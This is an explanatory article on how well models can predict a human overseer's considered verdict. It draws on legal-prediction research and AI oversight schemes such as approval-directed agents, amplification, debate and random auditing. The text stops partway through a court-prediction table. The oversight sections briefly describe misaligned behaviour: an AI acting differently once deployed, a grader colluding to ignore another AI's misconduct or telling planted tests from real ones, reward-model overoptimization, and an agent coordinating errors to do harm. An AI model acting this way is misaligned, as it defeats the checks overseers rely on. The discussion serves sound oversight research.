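# How well a model can predict an overseer's considered verdict

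## What it means to predict a considered verdict

A considered verdict is the conclusion a person reaches after adequate time, information and reflection. People most often try to predict such verdicts in law, where a client wants to know how a court is likely to rule before paying for a lawsuit. AI safety researchers study the same problem because several proposals for supervising AI systems depend on it. In those proposals, a human overseer decides whether an AI's output is acceptable but has no time to examine every output, so a model predicts what the overseer would have concluded.

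Suppose an AI system writes a ninety-page report for a dam operator on how far they can safely raise the water level. An experienced dam engineer would need a full day to assess it, redoing some of the calculations and checking where the soil data came from. A predictor, meaning a model that estimates what verdict a given person or court will reach, processes the report in seconds and gives a 92% chance that the engineer would approve it. If that estimate is reliable, the engineer can spend the day on other work and the operator can have a thousand such reports assessed each week, but an unreliable estimate could be mistaken for an expert's opinion.

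People want to predict considered verdicts because reaching them takes a long time. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from the research organisation Ought, estimates that a single verdict could take five hours of deliberation and research. Machine learning works best with many such examples.

### How much reflection is enough

The word "adequate" in the definition is vague, and researchers have interpreted it differently. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, call a judgment fast if a person makes it in roughly 30 seconds or less. A slow judgment may involve lengthy reasoning, research, experiments and discussion. The paper's examples of slow judgments include a doctor's advice after a thorough examination and a researcher's rating of a paper after reading it carefully.

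A person's verdict can change considerably with the time they spend on a question. In the talk slides *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans imagines Alice assessing Mitt Romney's claim to have cut the size of the Massachusetts government. Alice gives the claim a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after about five minutes, 25% after nine minutes, and 0% after long research, perhaps five days. A second person, Bob, starts at 55%, rises to 70% and stays there through his last listed estimate. A model therefore has to predict a particular person's verdict after a particular amount of work.

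The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano sets a far more demanding standard in *implementing our considered judgment*. Christiano imagines spending a few days on a question with all the usual tools and an oracle that instantly returns Christiano's own considered judgment on any other question. The oracle's answers are what the same process would produce for those questions, so the definition refers to itself. Formally, let J be a function that answers questions, and let R[J] be the answers Christiano would give after a few days with access to J. J is the considered judgment when J = R[J], meaning that further reflection with J's help would not change the answers. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided J may give randomised answers.

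The theorem does not guarantee that J is good. Christiano concedes that a four-year-old's considered judgment on political economy would be poor even with the oracle, and hopes that adults with several days to think are past whatever threshold the child falls short of. A fixed point might also be a harmful answer that leads whoever reads it to give the same answer again.

### Three targets

A predictor might aim at the verdict the person will actually give, the verdict they would give after ideal reflection, or the correct answer, and all three can differ. Suppose the dam report recommends raising the water by three metres. After a day's work the engineer agrees, having checked the arithmetic but not the soil data in the appendix. Given a month, the original drilling records and some colleagues to argue with, the same engineer would notice that the soil data came from a different site, and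 would settle on one metre. The dam can actually take two, but no amount of thought about the existing surveys would reveal this, because the rock underneath is stronger than any of them shows. Christiano makes the same point using the weight of Mars, which a person can get right through reflection only if they have the relevant information or can collect it.

Some questions probably have no correct answer apart from somebody's verdict. For example, how useful a lecture is to a student depends partly on what the student wants. Evans gives this as a reason to predict the person's slow judgment rather than the truth, even in a test built from political statements. His other reason is that the test's "true" and "false" labels are themselves expert verdicts, and some of them are wrong.

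A lawyer advising a client wants to predict the actual verdict, even if the court will get the law wrong. Someone overseeing an AI wants to predict the ideal verdict or the correct answer, but can train and test a predictor only on actual verdicts. Better prediction does not remove this mismatch. If the engineer overseeing the AI never checks appendices, a strong predictor will learn this and forecast approval for a report whose errors are all in the appendix, and the forecast will be scored as correct. Two predictors could also agree on every recorded verdict, and so get the same score, but differ on a report too misleading for the engineer to see through. One would forecast the engineer's mistaken verdict, and the other would forecast what the engineer would conclude if the mistake were pointed out.

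### Accuracy and the base rate

Accuracy, the share of verdicts a predictor gets right, means little on its own. If a higher court reverses the lower one in 70 of 100 appeals, someone who has read none of them can score 70% by always guessing "reverse". That 70% is the base rate, the share of cases that end in the most common outcome. A model that scores 76% has closed only a fifth of the gap between the base rate and a perfect score, since (76 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 0.2. With only 100 cases, even that gain could be luck, because a predictor that is right 70% of the time in the long run would get 76 or more right about one time in nine.

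Perfect accuracy may be unattainable, because the same expert might decide the same case differently on another day.

The numbers in the example are close to real ones. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* lists 938 reversals among the 1,313 cases in which the US Supreme Court has released opinions since 2007, or 71.4%. The rate ranged from 62.7% in the 2011 term to 81.8% in the 2021 term. A model that was right 76% of the time in every term would have done much better than always guessing reversal in the 2011 term, but worse in the 2021 term. The Texas Supreme Court reversed in 75.8% of the 64 cases it heard and decided in 2025–26, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics*. Always guessing reversal there would have been about as accurate as the model.

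In AI oversight the base rate could be even more lopsided, since most outputs may well be fine. If 980 of 1,000 reports deserve approval, a predictor that always outputs "approve" scores 98% and lets every bad report through. One that catches 15 of the 20 bad reports but wrongly rejects 30 good ones scores 96.5%, though any sensible operator would prefer it.

### Probabilities, the Brier score and calibration

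Turning "92% likely to approve" into a flat "approve" throws information away. The Brier score keeps it. For each case, take the stated probability of an outcome, subtract 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the mean of these squares, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability in case i, oᵢ is 1 or 0, and N is the number of cases. Stating a 0.7 chance of reversal for all 100 appeals costs 0.3² = 0.09 in each of the 70 reversals and 0.7² = 0.49 in each of the other 30. The total is 21, so the score is 0.21. Stating 0.5 every time would give 0.25. Stating certainty of reversal every time would give 0.30, although its accuracy is the same 70%, because squaring punishes confident errors heavily.

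Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated predictor gives an outcome a 90% probability, that outcome occurs about 90% of the time. Predicting 0.7 for every appeal is perfectly calibrated here but doesn't help tell one appeal from another, so calibration alone doesn't prove skill.

Another model might give 50 of the appeals a 0.9 chance of reversal and the other 50 a 0.5 chance. If 45 of the first group and 25 of the second end in reversal, its calibration is also perfect and its accuracy is still 70%, since it can do no better than a coin toss on the second group. But its Brier score falls to 0.17, because it has picked out cases in which reversal is very likely. This may be more useful to an overseer than a few points of accuracy, because the operator could rely on the prediction for the first group and send the second to the engineer.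 Evans and colleagues similarly looked for algorithms that are confident where they have learned a pattern and suitably uncertain everywhere else. They did not expect highly accurate predictions of slow judgments on hard tasks.

### Leakage

A predictor can also score well because of leakage, which occurs when information about the outcome reaches the predictor through its inputs or training data. Legal research is especially prone to leakage because the easiest text to obtain is the published judgment, which the court writes after it has decided. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) describes a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, of which only 12 actually did. Many of the others gave the model the text of the final judgment, including the verdict. The few models that made real predictions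 were much less accurate.

Removing the verdict from a case's text can leave other clues to the outcome. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims from UK Employment Tribunal decisions, sorting the outcomes into win, loss and other. The prediction models received only a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, which a language model had written under instructions to omit the outcome. In about a quarter of the test claims, at least one of two expert readers still found language that gave the outcome away.

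The researchers tested how much suspected giveaway phrases, such as "claimant failed to", helped a model predict the outcome. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that averages performance across the three outcomes so that a model cannot do well by ignoring the rare one. A simple model using three-word phrases scored 62.3, and a version limited to 200 suspected giveaways scored 56.1. Law PhD students specialising in employment law, predicting from the same summaries, scored about 51. When the researchers retrained the model without the 200 phrases, it still scored 61.6.

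Watson and colleagues conclude that models exploit leaks when they can but find useful signal without them. The first claim is better supported than the second. A language model compiled the list of phrases that give away the outcome, and on a sample of 30 phrases it agreed with a law professor only 53% of the time. The list includes "unauthorised deduction from", which looks more like part of the name of a claim than a hint about who won it. Deleting phrases also doesn't change which facts were included. A court writing up its decision may well recount the facts that support it, and a summary of that account will have the same slant.

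Leakage through training data is harder to detect. A language model whose training data included a ruling, or a news story about it, can reproduce the outcome without predicting it. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 test from outside law in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming-contest problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The obvious remedy is to test models on verdicts issued after their training data ends, though outsiders often cannot check what a developer has added since.

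### Why courts, and how far the comparison goes

Court verdicts are useful for testing prediction because they come with reasons, a public record and the names of the people responsible, and because the losing side often contests them. A researcher can collect thousands of considered verdicts without paying anyone to deliberate. Other fields leave less detailed records. Evans and colleagues observe, for example, that reviewers of academic papers do not disclose whether they spent ten minutes or two hours on a paper.

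Some of the difficulties in predicting court rulings would also apply to predicting an overseer's verdicts. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the available documents may omit part of the context, and that the result can depend on how a particular judge interprets the arguments. The law and the judges also change over time, so the training data becomes outdated.

The disputes that reach a court are not a random sample, because some disputes are more likely to settle than others, as Klerman and Lee emphasise in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. The US Supreme Court then narrows the sample further. According to Ballotpedia, it receives 7,000 to 8,000 petitions a year and hears argument in about 80 cases. If the disputes that drop out mostly have foreseeable results, accuracy on the rest understates how well a predictor could do across all disputes. An overseer's workload would not be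 filtered this way unless somebody built a filter, so average accuracy might be high even if the few outputs that matter most were as hard to predict as Supreme Court cases. A court also hears from an opponent who is paid to find flaws in the other side's argument, whereas the dam engineer reads the report alone.

A bigger difference is that nobody trains litigants against a model of the judge. Lawyers already tailor their arguments to the judges, though, and may soon have software to practise on. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) built simulators that imitate a named Supreme Court justice's questions, but not the justice's vote, and tested them on 62 cases argued in 2024. Human raters often found the questions realistic, but the simulators asked too narrow a range of question types and were sycophantic, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to challenge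 advocates.

A lawyer who rehearses this way gets some practice and then faces the real court. An AI in training may instead face a reward model, a predictor whose output serves as the training signal. The reward model can score the AI's outputs many thousands of times, and each round of training shifts the AI towards outputs that score well, including some that the overseer would not rate highly. Court records contain no example of this process, so a predictor's accuracy on past rulings is weak evidence of how accurate it would remain during such training.

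## What oversight schemes require of the prediction

Different proposals for supervising AI with predicted verdicts use the predictions to choose an AI's next action, generate its training data, settle an argument between two AIs or select outputs for human review. These uses require different kinds of accuracy.

### Approval-directed agents

Before each action, Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent predicts how highly the overseer would rate each option after considering it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes one version in which the agent assumes the overseer understands the situation and has a few hours to rate the action from 0 to 1. In most cases the overseer doesn't actually rate the action, so one person can supervise many agents.

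The agent acts only on plans that look good to both itself and the overseer, so the less capable of the two limits the agent's choices. But Christiano expects mistakes in the design to do less harm. An overseer who rates actions carelessly would get a mediocre agent, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its owner and hide the problem. However, an agent searching for high ratings may find actions that the overseer would approve only by mistake. Christiano suggests making the agent's internal steps subject to approval too, so that looking for such mistakes would itself earn a low rating.

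This agent needs to predict more than the most likely verdict, as one of Christiano's examples shows. An agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the agent drives. If a safe crossing instead earns 1, a collapse earns 0 and waiting always earns 0.995, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent waits. Its beliefs about the bridge haven't changed, but the ratings now reflect how much worse a collapse is than a delay. A forecast that the dam engineer is 92% likely to approve a report is also insufficient, because it leaves out how bad the outcome would be in the other 8% of cases.

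### Amplification and distillation

Some questions are too hard for one person to answer, even with several hours. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose giving the person AI help. In the first step, called amplification, the person splits a question into subquestions, an AI answers them, and the person combines the answers. In the second, called distillation, the AI learns to produce the combined answer directly. The improved AI can then help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

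Having a person do this for every training question would cost too much, so a second model learns to imitate the person. Training runs four processes at once:

1. People split questions and combine answers with the AI's help, and the system records each decision.
2. The second model learns to predict those decisions.
3. That model takes the person's place and, with the AI's help, answers many more questions.
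4. The AI learns from the resulting answers.

Ought says it worked on the 2018 project with Evans and colleagues partly because distillation in its early stages resembles predicting slow judgments.

The model of the person has to predict responses to whatever the AI currently says, so Christiano and colleagues update it throughout training as the AI changes. Small errors could also build up. If a question takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of getting them all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, assuming that errors are independent and nothing later corrects them.

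The paper's experiments used five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The AI learned them almost as fast as it did when trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a perfectly consistent, hand-written algorithm took the place of the person, so the experiments show that the cycle can work when the "person" is about as predictable as possible. They don't show whether people can split up messy real questions, or whether a model could learn how they do it.

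### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AIs argue in front of a human. Each AI answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, and the human decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

A debate can reduce a large question to a small one. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million. Bob thinks the total is wrong, so Alice must also say how many are in each half of the range. If Bob is right, at least one of those counts is also wrong, and he picks it. After about 20 halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the human can check. In the same way, a rival AI could direct the dam engineer to the line in the appendix that gives the wrong drilling site. The method works only if lying is harder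 than refuting a lie. It could fail on what researchers call an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither AI can find with a feasible amount of computation.

Training requires many debates, so judging them all would take people a long time even if each verdict were quick. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest training a reward model to predict the human's decision and using it to judge most debates. They argue that the reward model can be less capable than the debaters, since judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Researchers could measure how often the reward model agrees with the human by having both judge the same debates.

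In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debaters also predict what a person would say about each step, and real raters answer only the questions needed for the final check. Once training ends, no human takes part, and the system accepts one AI's output unless the other points out a flaw. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures human effort as the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to reach the right decision, and concludes that complex tasks may need very little human judgment.

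An AI that replaces the human judge may not respond to a debate as people do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI graders, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The AI graders were giving their own answers, not forecasting people's, and they had much less room to improve. Still, the results are a reason to train the replacement on human verdicts rather than assume that a capable model will reach them without that training.

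### Cheaper AI graders

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), aims for human feedback as good as it would be if the human understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect without limit. The plan would use debate and similar methods to get close to this standard. These methods would take too many resources to use on every output, so AI graders that need fewer resources would extend the feedback to the rest, scoring outputs during training and monitoring them after release.

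Shah and colleagues expect a limited amount of expensive oversight to be enough to prevent harm in the average case. They want the graders to address rare failures, such as an AI that behaves well in training but changes once it encounters convincing evidence that it is in real use. A grader therefore has to be most reliable on the cases where it has the least experience. It will often also be weaker than the AI it oversees.

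The plan's answer is for graders to recognise when they can't judge a case reliably and pass it to a stronger system or a person. To make this possible, their confidence should be calibrated against the most reliable oversight available. A fast first filter might raise many false alarms but miss very little, and slower, more precise graders would then examine what it flags. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that language models are still unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty.

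A grader could also be misaligned and deliberately ignore the other AI's bad behaviour. To collude successfully, it would have to ignore the bad behaviour nearly every time, since flagging even half the cases would probably expose the other AI. Developers can therefore plant artificial failures and see whether the grader reports them. The test doesn't work if the grader can tell planted failures from real ones.

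### Checking a small share of decisions

All these schemes need a way to check whether the predictions are right. Christiano proposes random checking in *human in the counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs feedback, there is a small probability, perhaps 0.001%, that it asks a human for a real verdict, which may arrive long afterwards. Whether or not it asks, the system acts on its prediction of what the human would say if asked. The real verdicts are used to train and test the predictor.

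Because the coin toss does not depend on the content of the decision, the checked decisions are a random sample of all of them. The predictor cannot be selectively more accurate on the checked decisions unless it can predict the toss. If the dam engineer instead checked only reports that looked odd, the error rate on those would not apply to the others.

A random audit gives a good estimate of average accuracy. Measuring an error rate θ with standard error τ (the typical size of the estimate's sampling error) takes about θ(1 − θ)/τ² checks. With 10,000 checks and a true error rate of 2%, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, and it is almost the same whether the system made one million decisions or a billion. An AI grader can reduce the number of human checks needed, but *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that it saves money only if it is informative enough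 to offset the cost of running it and correcting for its errors.

Random checks can miss rare errors. Suppose that ten of a million decisions are catastrophic and humans check a random 1%. Each catastrophic decision has a 99% chance of going unchecked, so the chance that the checks miss all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A predictor that got only those ten wrong would be 99.999% accurate and would probably get a perfect score on the checks. At 95% confidence, a perfect score on 10,000 checks rules out only error rates above about 0.03%, or about 300 errors in a million decisions.

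More checking helps slowly and at great expense. The table uses Ought's estimate of five hours per verdict.

| Share checked | Human hours | Chance of checking at least one of the ten | Chance of checking all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 50 | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 10% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 500,000 | 65% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 2,500,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 4,950,000 | almost 100% | 90% |

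Even a check that lands on a catastrophic decision may not prevent it, because the system doesn't wait for the human's answer before acting.

Good average accuracy is enough when no small group of decisions matters much. Christiano calls this the low-stakes setting in *low stakes alignment*. If the system starts making mistakes on a new kind of case, developers can retrain it before the damage becomes irreversible. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, k the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than ρk√T. If ρ is $1 and k is 100, this allows a loss on the order of $100,000 over a million decisions, or ten cents per decision, and one cent per decision over 100 million. The bound is useless when a single decision can do enormous damage, such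 as bursting a dam, because ρ is then too large.

Two assumptions limit this argument even when stakes are low. It assumes a perfect training objective, but an overseer's predicted verdict is imperfect. The standard proof also covers only convex problems, in which training cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than similar solutions but not the best overall. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly but cannot prove it.

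*Learning with catastrophes* deals with failures too bad to allow even once. Christiano suggests having a second AI invent situations in which the first would fail, so that developers can train against them beforehand. But Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* proposes training several predictors and consulting the human when they disagree. This could catch all ten catastrophic decisions with only a few human verdicts if at least one predictor gets each decision right, but it would catch none if the predictors all make the same mistakes on them.

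### Four premises

The case for relying on predicted verdicts has four premises:

1. The overseer's considered verdict tracks what we want.
2. A model can predict that verdict from the information it sees.
3. The predictions remain accurate on the new cases that a trained AI produces.
4. The errors that remain are tolerable.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their argument requires a limit on the human's systematic errors and a separate limit on the errors of the model that simulates the human. They expect random errors to average out over training, but systematic errors would not, and the paper leaves open how small those must be.

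The evidence so far on whether human verdicts track the truth is discouraging, though it comes mostly from quick verdicts by non-specialists. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected ratings from 416 online workers on 3,957 safety-related questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three workers was correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. The researchers had chosen tasks that AI models often got wrong. An engineer with a full day and the right training should do better, but developers who collected ordinary ratings and called them considered verdicts could end up with a training signal as poor as this one.

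Whether a verdict is predictable depends partly on what the overseer does to reach it. If the dam engineer phones the drilling company and learns that a borehole was in the wrong place, a predictor given only the report lacks this information. At best it can estimate how often such calls reveal a problem. Amplification reduces this information gap because the person works from the question and the AI's answers, which the model of the person also receives. Some gap remains because the person also draws on years of experience.

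Random checks of past decisions provide less support for accuracy on new cases than for the schemes' other premises. The risk is overoptimization, where training an AI too hard to score well with a reward model makes the real verdict on its outputs worse. Fresh checks during training would help if retraining the reward model keeps pace with changes in the AI.

How many errors are tolerable depends on what the AI can do with them. Buhl and colleagues imagine a research agent in an isolated data centre that runs for about twelve hours before a reset. They assume that the agent coordinates all its errors to do as much harm as possible. If it takes 20,000 actions between resets and 0.1% of them are bad, the developers must show that no 20 bad actions could together cause an unacceptable outcome. They can make this easier to show by limiting what the agent can reach, without improving the predictor.

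### Does reflection have a single endpoint?

The premise that considered verdicts reflect what we want has a long history in moral philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls describes considered judgments as those people make when their moral sense is least likely to be distorted. The people making them are confident and calm, and have nothing to gain from a particular answer. An engineer whose bonus depends on approving the report does not meet these conditions, however long they think about it.

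Reflection cannot supply missing facts, so Rawls's conditions give more reason to trust a verdict on how to weigh a town's water supply against flood risk than a verdict on the strength of the rock under the dam.

Considered judgments are also only a starting point for Rawls. People compare them with general principles, revise whichever they find less convincing, and continue until the two fit together. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium and leaves open whether there is only one.

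There may well be several considered verdicts. Suppose the engineer believes that nobody should approve a water level while soil data is missing, and also that nobody should leave a town short of water to avoid a tiny risk. Then a report comes in that puts the two beliefs in conflict. The engineer could reach a consistent position by giving up either one, and the choice might depend on whether they spoke first to the geologist or to the mayor. Christiano's fixed-point definition of considered judgment has the same difficulty, since it may have many solutions.

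This problem affects some proposals more than others. DeepMind's standard of unlimited reflection makes most sense if reflection eventually settles on a verdict. The approval-directed agent can predict the overseer's rating after a few hours of reflection, which only requires choosing when to stop. Christiano prefers the shorter period because very long reflection might change a person's priorities, perhaps by convincing them that they live in a simulation. However, a few hours may leave mistakes that a month would correct.

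The possibility that reflection could lead an overseer to several different endpoints is less of a problem for oversight than for a complete theory of ethics, because the overseer only has to decide whether an output is acceptable. After any plausible line of reflection, for example, the overseer would reject a report that uses soil data from the wrong site. The difficult outputs are those on which different lines of reflection lead to different verdicts. In these cases, an AI that chooses which considerations the overseer sees first might also be choosing the verdict.

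### Law as prophecy, and what a forecast leaves out

Lawyers have argued for more than a century about how a verdict relates to a prediction of it. In his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*, Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on Massachusetts's highest court, defined law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He took the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares nothing for morality and wants only to know which actions will be punished. That person's lawyer needs only a good forecast of the ruling.

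The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a judge cannot see the law as a prediction of what courts will decide. A judge treats the law as a reason for ruling one way, and a forecast of their own ruling gives them no such reason. Hart compares the judge to the scorer in a game, who has to apply the scoring rule even though players may predict what the scorer will say.

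Hart's objection applies to an overseer who uses the forecast to reach the verdict being forecast. If the dam engineer signs every report that the predictor forecasts they would approve, the predictor will be perfectly accurate whatever it predicts, and the engineer's signature will provide no evidence about the dam.

Partial deference causes a milder version of the problem. Let e be the rating the engineer would give after examining the report alone, p the predicted rating, and w the weight the engineer gives to the prediction. The engineer then records (1 − w)e + wp. If e is 0.4, p is 0.9 and w is 0.5, the engineer records 0.65, and retraining the predictor on that rating halves its error. If w is 0.9 instead, the engineer records 0.85 and halving the error takes about seven rounds of retraining, while if w is 1, retraining never reduces the error.

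People do seem to defer in this way. Shi and colleagues found that, on questions Sonnet got wrong, groups of unassisted raters answered correctly 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that saw up to three answers suggested by Sonnet. They caution that they did not design the comparison to establish cause.

A scheme can answer Hart's objection by having the model predict the verdict that the overseer would reach without seeing the prediction. In a random check, the engineer should receive the report but not the forecast, and decide from the soil data and the calculations. The predictor is then an outsider, like a lawyer advising a client, and Hart does not object to outsiders predicting a court's decision. When the engineer accepts a forecast for an unchecked report, they are relying on evidence about what they would have decided, much as they might rely on a trusted colleague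 who knows their standards.

This reply depends on real verdicts continuing to exist. Christiano considers a further step in which nobody acts as overseer, and the predictor forecasts what a person would say if they had been trained for the role. There would then be no verdict to check the forecast against. Even in the ordinary scheme, an overseer who steps in once a century may have forgotten how to do the job. Christiano thinks this is easy to avoid, because one person could oversee thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day. Those reviews must also produce reasons for the decisions, because a forecast doesn't include them. For example, a forecast that the engineer would approve the higher water level doesn't explain to the town why that level is safe.

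## Statistical models of past court rulings

Researchers build a predictor from past rulings by listing each case's characteristics and outcome, then using an algorithm to find which combinations of characteristics tend to go with a particular outcome. How well this works depends heavily on which characteristics the algorithm receives and when they were recorded.

### Two centuries of Supreme Court votes

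*A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) describes a model that could have run in any term since 1816. It keeps working when justices retire, die or miss a case. An earlier model, which competed against legal experts in the 2002 term, worked only while the same nine justices sat together.

The model's data comes from the Supreme Court Database, in which legal scholars code each case on up to 240 variables. Some of the model's input variables describe the case: the legal issue, the parties, the month of argument, the court it came from, whether that court's decision was liberal or conservative, and why the Supreme Court agreed to hear it. Others summarise each justice's history, such as how often they have voted to reverse or dissented, and how far their usual politics are from the lower court's decision. The researchers turned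 categories into yes-or-no columns, so the 13 possible reasons for hearing a case became 13 columns. The table has 1,501 columns and a row for each justice's vote in each case.

A decision tree predicts a vote through a series of yes-or-no questions about these columns. The first might be whether the lower court's decision was liberal, and the second whether the justice is more conservative than the rest of the Court. If both answers are yes, the tree might predict a vote to reverse. A single tree easily fits coincidences in the past votes, so a random forest combines many trees, each trained on a different random sample of those votes and using only random subsets of the columns. The forest averages the trees' predictions, so if 80 of 125 trees predict reversal, it gives reversal a 64% chance. Averaging tends to cancel out the coincidences, which differ from tree to tree, and keep the real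 patterns, which recur. The model predicts every justice's vote this way, and predicts that the Court will reverse if most of those votes are for reversal.

To avoid leakage, Katz and colleagues trained the model for each term only on earlier terms, so a ruling from December does not affect the predictions for January of the same term.

The model may still use some information that was unavailable before the ruling. One feature is the time between argument and decision, which is informative because the Court's quickest decisions are nearly all unanimous. In live use this number would rise until the Court ruled, but the historical data contains the final figure, so the scores describe forecasts made just before a ruling. Experts also code the database shortly after each case ends, according to *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021).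 Their description of the issue may therefore reflect how the Court framed it.

For 1816 to 2015, the model correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9% of more than 240,000 votes. Always guessing "reverse" would have done badly, because the Court reversed in only about 40% of cases over the full period, although it reversed in 63% over the last 35 terms. The researchers therefore compared the model with a rule that guesses whichever outcome was more common over the previous ten terms. That rule got 67.5% of cases and 66.2% of votes right. The model made about a twelfth fewer errors than the rule on cases and about a sixth fewer on votes. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because the researchers picked the ten-term window knowing that it suited the data.

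The average also hides a recent decline: the model beat simple rules for more than a century but did less well against them under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005. Katz and colleagues suspect that the Roberts Court is less predictable than its immediate predecessors. For anyone using such a model now, its results from those years matter more than those from the nineteenth century.

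### Predicting one vote from the other eight

In *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2011) correctly predicted 83% of individual votes without any information about the content of the case. Their model predicts a justice's vote from the other eight justices' votes in the same case and the Court's past votes. It sorts the justices into groups and the cases into groups, and assumes that a justice's chance of siding with the party that appealed depends only on the justice's group and the case's group. The model averages over the possible groupings, giving more weight to those that fit the voting record better.

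Even without a model, guessing that the ninth justice agrees with most of the other eight is right 71% of the time. In 5–4 decisions, however, this majority rule does worse than a coin toss. If the ninth justice is one of the five in the majority, the others split 4–4 and the rule amounts to a random guess. If the ninth justice is one of the four dissenters, the others split 5–3 and the rule is always wrong. Its expected accuracy is (5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0) / 9, or about 28%. The model gets 77% of these votes right because justices tend to form the same alliances in similar cases. When the researchers shuffled the votes within each case, which destroyed the alliances but kept the totals, the model's overall accuracy fell to 71%, the same as the majority rule.

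Predicting one justice's vote from the other eight is not forecasting, because the Court announces all nine votes together. The method would be more useful for estimating how an absent member of a review panel would have voted.

It also shows that some people's verdicts are much easier to predict than others'. In divided cases, Thurgood Marshall's votes were 64% more predictable than they would have been in a shuffled court, while Arthur Goldberg's were only 2% more predictable, though Goldberg did not serve for long. John Paul Stevens, who did not vote consistently with the same colleagues, was relatively hard for the model to predict. But the legal experts in the 2002 contest, who had studied the cases, found him the easiest justice to predict. An overseer might likewise seem erratic because the predictor has the wrong information.

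### When the court writes the facts

Few courts have a database like the Supreme Court's, so researchers elsewhere often work directly from text. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) studied 584 of its cases on torture and degrading treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. They chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so the base rate was 50%. Their model counted common phrases of up to four words and grouped related phrases into topics. It correctly predicted 79% of outcomes in cases held back from training.

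The account of the circumstances was the most informative part of each judgment, giving 76% accuracy by itself. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules.

But the Court writes that account itself, in the same document as the ruling. Aletras and colleagues acknowledge that the Court may have chosen and worded the facts to suit the outcome. They used judgments only because they had no access to the original applications. They expected the bias to be limited, since the Court usually relies on facts that national courts have already established and that the parties seldom dispute.

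Medvedeva and colleagues tested how much the choice of document affects prediction. For some applications, the Court sends the government concerned a summary of the complaint and a list of questions, often years before the judgment. The researchers trained three kinds of model on these early documents and, separately, on the facts sections of the eventual judgments. Both versions used the same cases and were tested on rulings from a later year than any in their training data.

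| Year of ruling | Test cases | Base rate (violation) | Best accuracy, facts from the judgment | Best accuracy, earlier documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 519 | 59.5% | 87% | 68% |
| 2019 | 540 | 57.6% | 92% | 67% |
| 2020 | 509 | 67.2% | 62% | 65% |

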